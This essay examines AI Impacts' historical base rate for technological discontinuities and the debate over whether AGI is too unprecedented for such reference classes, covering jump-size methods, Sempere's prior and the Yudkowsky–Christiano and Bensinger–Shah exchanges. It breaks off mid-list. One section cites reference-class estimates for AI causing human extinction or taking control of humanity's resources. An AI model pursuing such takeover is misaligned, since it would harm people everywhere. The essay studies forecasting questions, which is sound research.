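# AI Impacts' base rate for technological jumps and the objection that AGI is unprecedented

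## What AI Impacts measured and how rare the jumps were

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can. People who study its risks disagree about whether it will arrive gradually or in a sudden jump, which would leave less time to notice and fix problems. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for evidence in the history of technology. Its researchers studied many technologies, including ships, bridges, explosives and telegraph cables, and judged large, sudden jumps to be uncommon.

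Some people take that as a reason to doubt a leap to AGI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, cites the survey as evidence that large jumps are rare. Critics reply that nothing in the record resembles AGI, so the record provides no basis for predictions about it.

A base rate is how often something happens across a group of past cases, called the reference class. Forecasting from how similar cases turned out is taking the outside view. Tom Davidson did this for AGI, using reference classes alone and ignoring how anyone might build it, and put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8%. A number like his can serve as a prior, the probability someone gives a claim before considering the details of the case. An inside-view forecast is based on how the thing itself works. Ajeya Cotra built an inside-view model in 2020 from estimates of the brain's computation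 and the falling cost of computing, and arrived at a median date of 2052 for AI with an impact like the industrial revolution's.

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as a single advance that puts a measure of progress at least ten years ahead of its past trend. A fast takeoff is a transition from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI that happens so quickly that weaker AI has little time to change the world first. People often confuse the two, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* tries to distinguish them. Takeoff speed is measured in calendar time or economic growth. In the definitions collected in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

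Even a perfect base rate for discontinuities would not be a base rate for fast takeoffs, because a discontinuity is a departure from a trend, and the trend itself can be steep. If some measure of AI ability doubled every month, it would rise about four-thousandfold in a year with no discontinuity. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* forecasts the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Even if progress stays continuous, it gives about a 15% chance that this takes less than a year and about a 60% chance that it takes less than five. A discontinuity may also change very little if the trend is slow, as when the height of buildings jumps by a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate.

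### How to measure a jump

The researchers collected around ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty on their website, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that, for each suggestion, they then looked for measures that people might naturally care about and for which data existed. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, one such measure was the weight of cotton ginned per person per day. They never fully investigated around fifty of the suggestions, often because they lacked data.

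For each new record in a trend, the researchers compared the gain with what the past rate of progress would have delivered. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the main write-up, which the group last substantially updated in April 2020, has a worked example. Suppose the last record stood at 600 units and progress had been running at 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development reaches 800. The gain is 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have really gone by, so the development is 95 years early. In general:

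size of jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

On an exponential trend, the same calculation is done with logarithms. A jump of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate and one of 100 years or more counts as large, so the 95-year example falls just short of large. Because of the subtraction at the end, there is no discontinuity if a measure stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once.

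The researchers could calculate a jump's size even when the past trend was unclear, so they also judged whether the jump was robust. They called a jump robust if the earlier records formed a clear enough trend that the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation. A large robust discontinuity had to meet this standard as well as the size threshold. The researchers did not score points with fewer than two earlier records, and they excluded first-of-a-kind measures, which are zero until the technology appears.

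### Ten events and several rates

Ten events passed both tests: the Pyramid of Djoser (about 2650 BC), the steamship *Great Eastern* (1858), the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, Germany's long-range Paris Gun (1918), the first non-stop transatlantic flight (1919), the George Washington Bridge (1931), the first nuclear weapons (1945), the first intercontinental ballistic missile (1957), and a ceramic superconductor that worked at a record high temperature (1987). The nuclear weapons exploited a newly discovered physical process.

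Whether ten is a small number depends on the denominator. The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, and one event can produce a jump in several trends.

| What one counts | Large robust discontinuities |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 12 of 38 (32%) |
| Share of new data points | 1.4% |
| Average number per trend per year | 0.001 |
| Share of a trend's total progress | 14% |

People who call such jumps rare usually mean the second or third row. At a steady rate of 0.001 a year, a trend has roughly a one in ten chance of a large robust jump in a century. Yet about a third of the trends had one somewhere in the period that AI Impacts examined, so a jump at some point in a trend's history is not extremely unlikely. The yearly figure also depends on how one averages. When the researchers pooled the years of all their trends, the rate of discontinuities was around 0.02% a year,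 but they warned that thousands of years of poor early data strongly affect that number.

The last row may be the most apt for AGI, because AGI is a level of ability and the question is whether AI will cross that level in a jump or in ordinary steps. A big jump spans many levels of progress, so a given level is much more likely to fall inside one than a given data point is to be one. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, interprets the 14% as the chance that a given level of progress arrives in a large robust discontinuity, which is ten times the share of data points that are such discontinuities. Grace, a lead author of the survey, also wrote that jumps had proved more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

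Trends in single features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each (of any size, robust or not), compared with 0.7 for other trends. Measures closer to a technology's purpose were smoother. For example, nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per weight than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Neither of the only two AI trends, the strength of chess programs and the error rate in an image-recognition contest, had a discontinuity of ten years or more. Grace remarked that two is not very many, and the image contest had only two years of earlier results from which to estimate a trend.

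Fifteen of the 38 trends had at some point changed pace sharply, and in fourteen of those a change of pace coincided with a discontinuity. After the 1987 superconductor, for instance, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, a jump is often the start of faster progress, which an AI forecast based only on the number of jumps would miss.

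### Picking trends and drawing curves

AI Impacts chose trends in which somebody suspected a jump, so these rates don't describe technology in general. The group describes its set of trends as heavily skewed towards large discontinuities, and therefore offers its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. On this reading, the true share of trends with a large robust discontinuity is below 32%, but the survey doesn't show how far below.

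Other errors could make the count too low, though. The researchers followed many trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that window. They also didn't call a jump robust where the data were thin, which helps avoid false positives but can leave out real jumps. For example, the real price of books in England dropped sharply after the printing press arrived, but printing is not on the list of ten because the record was short and a similar drop had come not long before. The selection does push the estimate upward, but it is less certain that the final numbers are an upper bound.

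The other difficulty is choosing which curve to fit to the earlier trend. AI Impacts treated trends as linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else, and did not generally search for a better fit. The size of a jump can depend heavily on this choice, as it does for the *Great Eastern*, a ship the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed to be about six times larger by volume than any other afloat. Without a long record for ships in general, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compared it with the Royal Navy's largest warships and calculated the jump using two different curves.

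The *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in tonnage (a measure of cargo capacity) and 407 years ahead in displacement (weight). These gaps are so large because earlier growth was slow. The navy's record tonnage rose from 1,883 in 1701 to 3,759 in 1852, a little under half a per cent a year, and at that rate a sixfold increase takes about four centuries.

But the naval figures fit a hyperbola rather well, meaning a curve that grows faster and faster and reaches infinity at a definite date. Plotting 1 divided by the cube of the tonnage gives points nearly on a straight line that hits zero in about 1869, when the curve implies ships of unlimited size. A ship launched in 1858 therefore cannot be more than eleven years ahead of this curve, however big it is. The *Great Eastern* is 11 years ahead by tonnage and 13 by displacement, and the eleven moderate jumps that the researchers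 had counted in naval tonnage disappear.

Neither curve is clearly the right one. The hyperbola fit past ships but went on to predict infinite size, and by many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who studied the same ship separately in *Discontinuous Progress*, got a third answer, 41 years, by counting how long it took for someone to build a longer ship. He had the same problem with the time needed to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was one year ahead of trend when Sempere measured progress in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead when he measured it in halvings of the time. By AI Impacts' standard, the first figure is not a discontinuity and the second is a moderate one.

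A forecaster who fits an accelerating curve to past progress will find fewer jumps, but should also expect enormous change in the last few years before the curve turns vertical. A low count of jumps obtained this way is hardly reassuring about takeoff.

### The argument of 2018

AI Impacts applied its base rate to AGI before it had the figures above. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* came out in February 2018, more than two years before Grace announced the expanded results, and its opening lines referred to an "extremely low base rate for all technologies". At the time, AI Impacts had verified around five jumps of more than ten years and said that its investigation was incomplete. The finished survey included 63 events that produced a discontinuity of that size, fifteen of them robust. AI Impacts last updated the AGI page in May 2020, a month after Grace's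 announcement, and left both the phrase and the count of five in place.

The old wording is partly defensible. The 2018 claim was about "natural and desirable metrics", and some of the jumps found later were in metrics that are neither. The Paris Gun, for example, made the list for how high its shells went, which few people have wanted to maximize for its own sake. Still, "extremely low" fits the yearly rate much better than it fits 32% of trends or 14% of progress.

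AI Impacts first asked how likely a particular discontinuity would be if one knew nothing special about AGI, and answered that it was quite unlikely. It then reviewed eleven arguments that AGI differs from other technologies in a way that makes a jump more likely, and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so". It therefore kept its initial view that a jump was unlikely, but added that many thinkers disagreed and that it considered the question open.

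This puts the burden of proof on whoever says that AGI is special, and how much evidence they need depends on the first step. The second step also relies on the first, because AI Impacts used the low base rate to answer some of the eleven arguments. One argument was that intelligence might rest on a single simple insight, so finding it would cause a jump. AI Impacts answered that society has invented many simple things, and that even if these are unusually prone to jumps, a jump remains unlikely because jumps are rare. Another argument was that the first AI able to replace a human at some task would have to be far better than humans at parts of it. AI Impacts answered that one kind of system often replaces another, so if large jumps are rare, such replacements cannot be causing many. Both answers would be weaker if the base rate were higher.

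### A check on fifty technologies

Sempere wanted a base rate that did not come from searching for jumps. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, assuming that its editors had not been thinking about discontinuities when they compiled it. He read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had included a jump. He thought that 19 had one, 13 might have, and 18 probably did not. He counted aviation, radar and the transistor among the discontinuous technologies. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

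He then guessed that closer investigation would confirm about a third of the twelve as large and robust in AI Impacts' sense. That leaves 4 in 50, which he rounded to a prior of about 10%. To estimate timing, he counted from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later, and left out printing because its long history would have outweighed the rest. The first big jump came after 88 years on average, so he put the chance at about 1% a year for a technology that has such a jump at all. Multiplying the 10% prior by this 1% gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' average.

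For AI, Sempere raised his estimate from 10% to about 30%, with a chance of perhaps 2% a year if AI is the kind of technology that jumps. He admitted that he had no principled way of reaching the higher figure. He drew on his experience as a forecaster and on the thought that GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, may itself have been a discontinuity. The increase is a hunch. The 10% deserves some confidence, though it too comes from one person's quick reading and a guessed fraction of one third. Sempere adds to AI Impacts' survey a sample that nobody picked for its jumps, and jumps are still not extremely rare in that sample.

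A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts survey thought that even this might be too high. Wikipedia's list mixes broad categories, such as robotics, with narrow ones, such as condoms. A broad category contains many separate technologies, so at least one of them has probably had a jump at some point, even if jumps are very rare. Counting by category therefore overstates the chance for any single technology. The commenter granted that AI may be better treated as a broad category, which would make a high rate about right. But the jump could then come anywhere in the field, and a jump in diagnosing cancer would be much less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

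Sempere later sorted his list by breadth. He found big discontinuities in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrower ones. Only medium-sized jumps showed the expected difference, at 29% against 10%. The commenter's point is logically sound, and fifty entries judged by one person do not refute it, but breadth does not seem to explain the 24%.

Another commenter objected to the whole exercise, arguing that anyone with enough archives, hindsight and variables to choose from can make anything look continuous. The number of coronavirus cases also followed a smooth curve, the commenter wrote, yet the pandemic took most of the world by surprise. The commenter thought it would be more useful to ask whether a change was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it. European ships may have improved steadily, but the change was hardly steady for the Aztecs. Sempere answered that he had not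 smoothed anything away, and that if he had, his 24% would be too low. This is a good defence of his own count, but a weaker one of AI Impacts, which he criticised for leaving out printing. It also does not address the point that a trend known only to a few specialists does not warn anyone else.

The same discussion showed that whether an advance in AI counts as a jump depends on the measure used. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, while the largest earlier language model, released months before, had 17 billion. But GPT-3's error at predicting text was close to the existing trend. One commenter calculated how far ahead of trend a secret national crash programme would be. Leading AI projects then cost around $100 million, and a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much. But the resources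 going into AI were already growing so quickly that this leap would be slightly less than four years ahead of trend, below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

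## Whether AGI belongs with any past technologies

The objection that AGI is unprecedented combines three claims:

1. AGI is too unlike past technologies to share a reference class with them.
2. A base rate taken from unlike cases carries no information about a new one.
3. AGI is new in a way that tends to produce jumps.

If AGI doesn't belong in a class with any past technology, and we can't learn about it from technologies unlike it, then AI Impacts' survey gives no reason to doubt a jump. A critic who expects a jump still has to show that AGI's novelty would cause one.

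Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, is a prominent defender of the view that AGI is unlike anything before it. In a 2021 conversation with Christiano and Cotra, he said he was "straight-up expecting AGI to be different". He added that if it were just like coal or nuclear weapons, he would worry about it no more than he does about them.

### When the outside view works

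The dispute predates the survey. In 2010 a LessWrong post argued that a subject's uniqueness should not exempt forecasts about it from the outside view. Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works well when there are a dozen past cases that differ from the new case no more than they differ from each other, as when predicting how long Christmas shopping will take. But someone forecasting twenty years ahead can choose among a hundred possible reference classes, and he thought that choosing one amounted to assuming the conclusion.

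Another commenter listed long-range forecasts that people using the outside view would have got right. In the 1890s people feared running out of coal, and in the 1960s they feared running out of food, but economies kept growing at about 2 to 3% a year. Yudkowsky suspected cherry-picking, because in every case things had turned out the same way as before. He asked what someone using the outside view would have predicted about nuclear weapons, powered flight or the internet. In his experience, people who appealed to the outside view usually meant that if something had never happened, it never would. He thought that people who reasoned from the details, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, had done better, though they should have been less sure of themselves. He had recommended that kind of caution in "The Weak Inside View", one of his essays in the collected debate of Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues.

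The commenter answered that people who take the outside view accept that unprecedented events happen and deny only that such events change much. Flight, for instance, had not raised the trend of economic growth.

Yudkowsky's complaint mostly does not apply to AI Impacts' base rate. The survey puts the chance of a jump above zero and counts nuclear weapons and the first non-stop transatlantic flight among its jumps, whereas a rule that the unprecedented never happens would put the chance at zero. Someone can use the survey and still expect AGI to arrive and transform the world.

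### Applying the criterion to the survey

AI Impacts' ten large robust discontinuities include an Egyptian pyramid, a suspension bridge, two telegraph cables and a ceramic superconductor. The pyramid predates the superconductor by more than four thousand years, and they have little in common in purpose or material. AGI is unlike all of them, but under Yudkowsky's criterion it falls outside the class only if it differs more from them than they differ from each other. A computer program that does intellectual work arguably differs no more from a telegraph cable than a pyramid does. Critics therefore can't reject the class just by pointing out how strange AGI would be.

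This helps the survey less than it might seem to, because almost anything can belong to a class whose members have little in common, and the average of such a class is a poor guide to any one member. The average length of past shopping trips is a good guess for the next one because the trips take roughly similar times, but technologies vary much more. AI Impacts found several times as many discontinuities in single features of products as in other trends. The average over such a mixed class is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but even modest evidence about which kind of case AGI is should outweigh it.

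The criterion also doesn't specify which similarities count. The relevant ones are those that affect whether progress is sudden or smooth, such as how many people are working on a problem and whether they are trying to improve the thing being measured. In those respects, a bridge and a superconductor could be similar to each other and AGI very different from both, or AGI could fall between them. Nobody can tell which without some idea of how AGI would work.

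### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side keeps answering with the class that suits it. He explained the term in 2012, in an exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which advises the driver but does not drive the car. Yudkowsky complained that everyone had a favourite analogy. The economist Robin Hanson compared AI to the farming and industrial revolutions, so he expected a competitive economy of many AIs living near subsistence. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected continued benefits for humanity because he compared AI to technologies that improve as steadily as computer chips.

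According to Yudkowsky, the game has three signs. First, there are many possible classes, and each player prefers a different one. Second, the members of the class resemble each other more than they resemble the new case, and someone may have picked them for having the desired outcome. Third, players cite the class to shut down further argument. He thought Google Maps and the review site Yelp were much more like each other than either was like strong AI, and that a great deal of software doesn't give advice to anyone.

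Karnofsky replied that they disagreed about how to use such comparisons and how useful they could be. He found it plausible that AGI would need a very different approach from normal software, but he wanted to know what the differences were and asked for examples from existing algorithms.

Another reply was that Yudkowsky had built the mistake into his definition, so that anyone who used a reference class well didn't count as playing the game. The reply added that refusing to use a class was also a way of playing, because it put AGI in the class of things that people understand best from low-level details. Yudkowsky answered sarcastically that atheism is a religion, too, and bald is a hair colour. He was right that declining to use a class is different from using one. But it is still a choice of method, and it is fair to ask how often long-range forecasts made from details have come true.

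The charge of choosing a reference class to suit a conclusion applies only partly to AI Impacts. Its researchers were looking for jumps, so they are unlikely to have picked cases for being smooth. They also described the question of AGI as open, which suggests they weren't trying to end the argument. But they did choose technology as the reference class, and the main alternative is the evolution of intelligence.

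### Humans and chimpanzees

In 2021 Christiano said he expected AI to develop like early computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels "or basically anything else". He thought Yudkowsky was treating it like nuclear weapons, which Christiano considered the outer limit of what was plausible. Yudkowsky said that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane was as good an example as the bomb, but he put the most weight on human evolution.

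His argument starts from the small biological difference between humans and chimpanzees. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but less than 10% of the impact on their environment. Evolution selected human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but those brains could also build nuclear plants. If AI crosses a similar threshold, a slightly weaker system could have a much smaller effect. He compared demanding early effects from weaker systems to asking how much *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, had contributed to global warming.

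Christiano had already answered this argument in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He wrote that chimpanzees are nearly useless at human work because evolution did not select for that usefulness. Evolution gradually improves whatever it selects for, while other abilities can change very quickly. AI developers will aim directly at usefulness, so it should improve more smoothly. AI Impacts gave much the same reply in its 2018 review, noting that evolution was not selecting for the things humans excel at. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* refers to this as the "changing selection pressures argument" and calls it disappointing that so few people had engaged with it.

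AI Impacts' later results give the argument some support, since progress was smoother on measures close to a technology's purpose than on single features. Christiano also argued that the chimpanzee case can prove only a limited amount. Suppose that, before seeing the evidence, someone gave probability *p* to his explanation, that evolution would produce such a gap even if intelligence were no more prone to jumps than other technologies. Observing the gap can then multiply the odds that intelligence is unusually prone to jumps by at most 1/*p*, which is a doubling if *p* is one half.

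When Yudkowsky and Christiano went through the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He granted that evolution worked under different conditions, but said this does not show that AI will improve smoothly. He also thought that theories designed to explain away the few contrary cases often deserve a low prior, which would make *p* small and the limit loose. He took the gap as evidence about which designs are possible. He reasoned that because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must open up a very wide range of abilities. AI developers could find a similar change whether or not evolution was selecting for it.

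This is a good argument that such a jump is possible, but a much weaker argument that it is likely, because we can't estimate a frequency from a single lineage. Yudkowsky also granted that progress towards generality should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for it, and he found it very plausible that the first AI with general intelligence would be weaker than a human.

The human case supports a jump in AI much more strongly on Yudkowsky's account of the brain than on Christiano's. Christiano guessed that the gap in intelligence between humans and other animals came mainly from larger brains with more neurons. Brain size had been growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds, and chimpanzees were already exceptionally clever compared with other animals. Yudkowsky asked why elephants, whose brains are three to four times as heavy as ours, had not become generally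 intelligent. Cotra replied that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons. Yudkowsky thought that human ancestors must have had better mental algorithms, which made a larger brain worth having. He accepted that intelligence would be less dangerous if evolution had simply got predictable gains from scaling up the same kind of brain.

They also disagreed about whether the change was sudden on its own timescale. Yudkowsky thought anyone extrapolating smooth trends a million years ago would have dismissed the idea of brains overtaking evolution. Even 20,000 years ago, he said, such a person would have seen only some handaxes and a species limited by its food supply. Christiano thought the acceleration was already visible by then, first in brains and later in culture, though he admitted nobody could have known where it would end. As with the *Great Eastern*, the size of the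 jump depends on which earlier trend one extrapolates.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised another difference in a discussion with Yudkowsky. Ngo said he had once found the human case fairly compelling but was less convinced after looking into the details, because humans took off partly through a sharp cultural shift that AI training will not include. Yudkowsky replied that AI has advantages that brains lack, such as the ability to run more and more of it. He also expected the history of AI to contain unfamiliar thresholds, since that history looks simple only to people who do not yet know it. Ngo answered that humans will fill in for whatever AI cannot yet do, which should make AI's thresholds less sharp. He thought culture made such a sharp difference for our ancestors because they had no other intelligent species to learn it from. Ngo's point seems to me the better guide to economic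 effects, but it is less reassuring about an AI that can work without people.

### AI so far as the reference class

Christiano wrote in his essay that past AI applications "seem like the closest analogies to AGI" and that key insights had played a relatively small part in them. In his conversation with colleagues, he suggested discussing only machine learning or technologies with meaningful economic impacts. He thought big jumps mostly happened where few people were working. Innovations usually start small and become more like industries as they grow, and he considered deep learning, the training of large neural networks, already an industry.

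Machine-learning systems do well as a reference class by Yudkowsky's criterion. They resemble each other much more than bridges resemble superconductors, and AGI would resemble them too if it came from the same methods on a larger scale. They are also easier to study than extinct hominids because we have records of their performance.

Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3 lacked a deep core of general intelligence and that AGI would first require a major change in design. Christiano saw no missing core and expected such systems to "gracefully glide up" to human level and beyond. If Christiano is right, AGI is another member of the reference class. If Yudkowsky is right, every member so far lacks that core, and their smooth progress is weak evidence about what happens once a system has it. People who disagree about how AGI will work will therefore disagree about its reference class, so appealing to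 the class can't settle the matter.

A commenter on the debate saw a similar problem with the rule that crowded fields progress smoothly. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. If a small group reached AGI suddenly with a new technique, a defender of the rule could say afterwards that the technique had been an uncrowded field. Christiano replied that new approaches usually start out worse than old ones, and that in important fields people invest heavily before the new approach overtakes the old. That makes the rule easier to test in advance, because the investment should be visible before the new approach takes the lead.

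Christiano did not treat his reference class as decisive. He gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, as defined by his own test of economic doubling times, and perhaps 10 to 20% to the more extreme future that Yudkowsky imagines. According to *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, even Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view predicts.

### How far the choice moves an estimate

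In 2023 Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for two possible results of superhuman AGI: human extinction, and AI control of the resources that people now have. These are different questions from whether progress will be discontinuous, but they show how much can depend on the class. For extinction, the averages over fifty years included:

| Reference class | Weighted average |
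|---|---|
| Species driven extinct by a newly intelligent species | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0.005% |

Combining the classes in different ways gave a chance of extinction by 2070 of anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a more than thousandfold difference. For control of resources, the chance ranged from 5% to 60%, a twelvefold difference.

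Some of these numbers depend heavily on choices made after picking a class. No invention has caused human extinction, so the figure for past inventions depends on a statistical starting assumption and on how many inventions are counted as threatening. With no extinctions among *n* inventions, the estimate is 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1), which is about 4.5% for ten inventions and 0.5% for a hundred.

Freitas-Groff considers the charge of reference class tennis informative but "not all that damning". Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows which one a high or low estimate relies on. People who rely more on what humans did to other animals should be more worried about AGI.

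Estimates probably vary less for discontinuities than for extinction, at least among technologies. Extinction estimates rest on very few events or none, whereas large technological jumps have happened often enough to count. Sempere's 10% and AI Impacts' 14% are similar in size, though they measure different things. Adding human evolution makes the estimate much less stable, because it is a single case and the two sides disagree about whether it was a jump.

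## Whether knowing how a technology works replaces the base rate

AI Impacts' survey could still be informative about AGI even if AGI works unlike anything in it. To dismiss the survey, a critic also needs the second premise, that a base rate from unlike cases carries no information about a new one. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for something close to this premise in September 2021, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued against it. Their exchange is part of a long written discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues.

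Bensinger had raised the problem shortly before, in a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He imagined one universe where some algorithm, different from current approaches, can reason about science as well as a person does without enormous computing power, and another where no such algorithm exists. He saw no reason why bridges or explosives should have improved more abruptly in the first universe. If they wouldn't have, records of bridges and explosives can't help anyone work out which universe we live in.

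### The superbomb and the bookshop

In Bensinger's main thought experiment, an alien announces in 1800 that totally new physics will one day let humans build bombs that can destroy at least a city. Bensinger asks how likely it is that the first such bomb will ignite the atmosphere or otherwise destroy the Earth.

Some people think AI is very unlikely to become vastly superhuman all at once, because nothing with so large an effect has happened before. Bensinger thought that the same reasoning would have led someone in 1800 to give a very small probability to a bomb destroying the Earth, and that this would be plainly wrong. He argued that if the bomb works by a different mechanism from gunpowder, its power depends on that mechanism, and nobody can estimate it at all closely without studying the physics. He called the history of boat and building sizes "a negligible input". He granted that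 someone in 1800 might have found valid grounds to suspect that the Earth would survive, but not to be confident of it.

He also asked who would build the bomb. He thought a lone inventor, who would need both a secret and a cheap way to use it, was less likely than a nation, but perhaps not dramatically less likely. Almost all of the story's strangeness comes from the existence of city-destroying bombs, which the alien has already vouched for. Similarly, he thought AGI from an obscure project sounds absurd mostly because general intelligence is so powerful, and only a little because the project is obscure.

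Cotra attributed to Christiano the view that new things first appear as poor prototypes, like the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and make a big difference only after much more investment. Bensinger disputed this view. He agreed that the first AGI systems would be poor compared with later ones, but argued that they could still be far better at thinking than the AI that came just before them. He knew of no physical mechanism that would prevent such a jump for technologies in general.

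He compared the base rate for all technologies to the fact that most shops don't sell books. It would be silly to stand in a bookshop and worry, for that reason, that it might not have the book you want. Once you know what kind of shop it is, the figure for shops in general no longer matters.

The shopper, though, has experience of other bookshops, which is a better guide. Nobody has experience of other AGIs, and the two sides interpret the one general intelligence we know, our own, differently. The listener in 1800 is even worse off, because he knows that the physics is new but not what it is, so he can't do the calculation that is supposed to replace the base rate.

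The outcome doesn't settle who was right. A low estimate of the chance that the bomb would destroy the Earth would have looked good afterward, but a similarly low estimate for the jump in explosive energy that did happen would have looked terrible. One commenter argued that a careful thinker in 1800 could have been fairly confident the Earth would survive, because meteors and volcanoes had never set off a runaway reaction. Another replied that people in 1800 would have seen the same things in a universe where any nuclear weapon ignites its surroundings.

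### Starting at 5%

Shah treated the base rate as a starting point. If one in 20 technologies in a class of things like boats and buildings had immediately made a large difference to the world, someone in 1800 should start with about a 5% chance that the superbomb destroys the Earth, then adjust that estimate as they learn more. An important detail like "entirely new physics" should change it.

His example of an ordinary prior was a random claim about a stranger: Alice, who lives somewhere in the United States, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. If you know nothing else about her, you can give this less than 10% and accept bets at ten to one. Learning that she loves Halloween should raise your estimate modestly, learning that she runs a haunted house every year should raise it a lot, and seeing the skeleton should make you almost certain. The first estimate was still reasonable, even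 though someone could rightly object throughout that the way to learn about Alice is to study her, not her neighbours.

The example also shows where Bensinger is right. Once you have seen the skeleton, other people's homes are irrelevant. In the same way, bridges would be irrelevant if we completely understood how AGI works, but a partial understanding only adjusts the estimate we get from the base rate.

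The one in 20 was made up for the example. In the comments, Sempere objected that his own rate for big jumps, 24%, was much higher than the 5% that people kept mentioning. Shah found 24% reasonable for a jump at some point in a field's history. But the argument about AI concerns a jump around the time AI reaches human level. That period is a small part of the field's history, so the chance of a jump then could be much lower even if the overall chance is 24%.

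Shah also had an answer to the puzzle of the two universes. If large sudden effects are rare in many unrelated fields, some common cause that nobody has identified may make them rare everywhere, and will probably continue to do so. Shah considered one more unknown cause a small thing to assume. The alternative is to treat each field as separate, so that evidence from one doesn't apply to another.

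People in the earlier discussion had proposed some common causes. Bensinger himself suggested that the world may be hard to understand and exploit, which would limit breakthroughs of every kind, including AGI. Ngo agreed, though less strongly than he thought Christiano would, and added the amount of competition in innovation as another cause. Carl Shulman, a researcher also in the discussion, thought useful ideas had proved so numerous and scattered that the contributions of thousands or millions of people average out. He expected AI progress to accelerate wildly once AI began improving AI, but he called an exceptional leap in software at the same moment a "separate, additional miracle". According to Cotra, the survey assumes little similarity between bridges and AI except that people are trying hard to improve both.

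This makes the history of technology relevant to how people would reach Bensinger's algorithm, even though it can't show whether the algorithm exists. When many people are searching, they will usually find weaker versions first, if any exist. But Cotra's description fits only part of the survey, because few people were trying to improve some of the things it measured, such as the height that shells reached.

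Bensinger accepted that appealing to an unknown common cause was a valid form of argument, but doubted it was strong enough to make a sudden AGI seem absurd. A 25% estimate for a world like the one Yudkowsky expects would not have puzzled him, but he couldn't see how anyone got to 5% just from observing that machine learning is a fairly efficient field.

### Whether AGI has anything like new physics

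Shah and Bensinger both thought that "totally new physics" would justify a large change in the estimate. Shah said that reference classes become harder to use in that case, but he wouldn't throw them out, because unknown common causes could apply to physics too. Bensinger allowed that the history of technology might be more useful if current AI systems were already known to be scaled-down humans.

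Shah and Bensinger disagreed about whether AGI has a feature equivalent to new physics. Shah compared reaching human level to building the first bridge longer than ten metres, or the first conventional bomb big enough to demolish a football stadium. People may care about these thresholds, but the mechanism doesn't change when they are crossed. Bensinger answered that he was pointing to humans, a known case, rather than appealing to mysterious physics. He compared this to the alien saying that the bomb would use processes like those in the Sun.

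Shah replied that this hint is only useful to someone who knows the Sun isn't a very large ordinary fire. A person in 1800 who thought it was one would expect bigger fires and bombs, and should stay near 5%. Shah saw no reason to think the human brain differed in kind from existing neural networks, so he stayed near 5% for AI. A commenter pointed out that physicists eventually had something close to a proof that chemical burning could not power the Sun. Nobody has a comparable proof that scaled-up neural networks could not do what brains do.

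By the end, Shah said he agreed with Bensinger's latest reply, and that most of what mattered was whether AGI involves anything like new physics. He guessed that it doesn't, especially if it arrives soon. On this point, the dispute had shifted from base rates to AI itself.

### What else past cases can show

Ngo wanted claims about how AI works to count for more than historical examples, but he thought that Bensinger was underrating the examples. Christiano and colleagues record three ways in which he thought they could be informative:

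- **Similar domains.** Two fields may work alike. Ngo found Bensinger's objection to this fairly compelling, but thought there might be deep similarities that nobody understands yet. The laws of statistics, for instance, apply in many fields.
- **Human effort and insight.** If great leaps of insight are rare, and there is a path to AGI that doesn't need one, people will more probably take that path.
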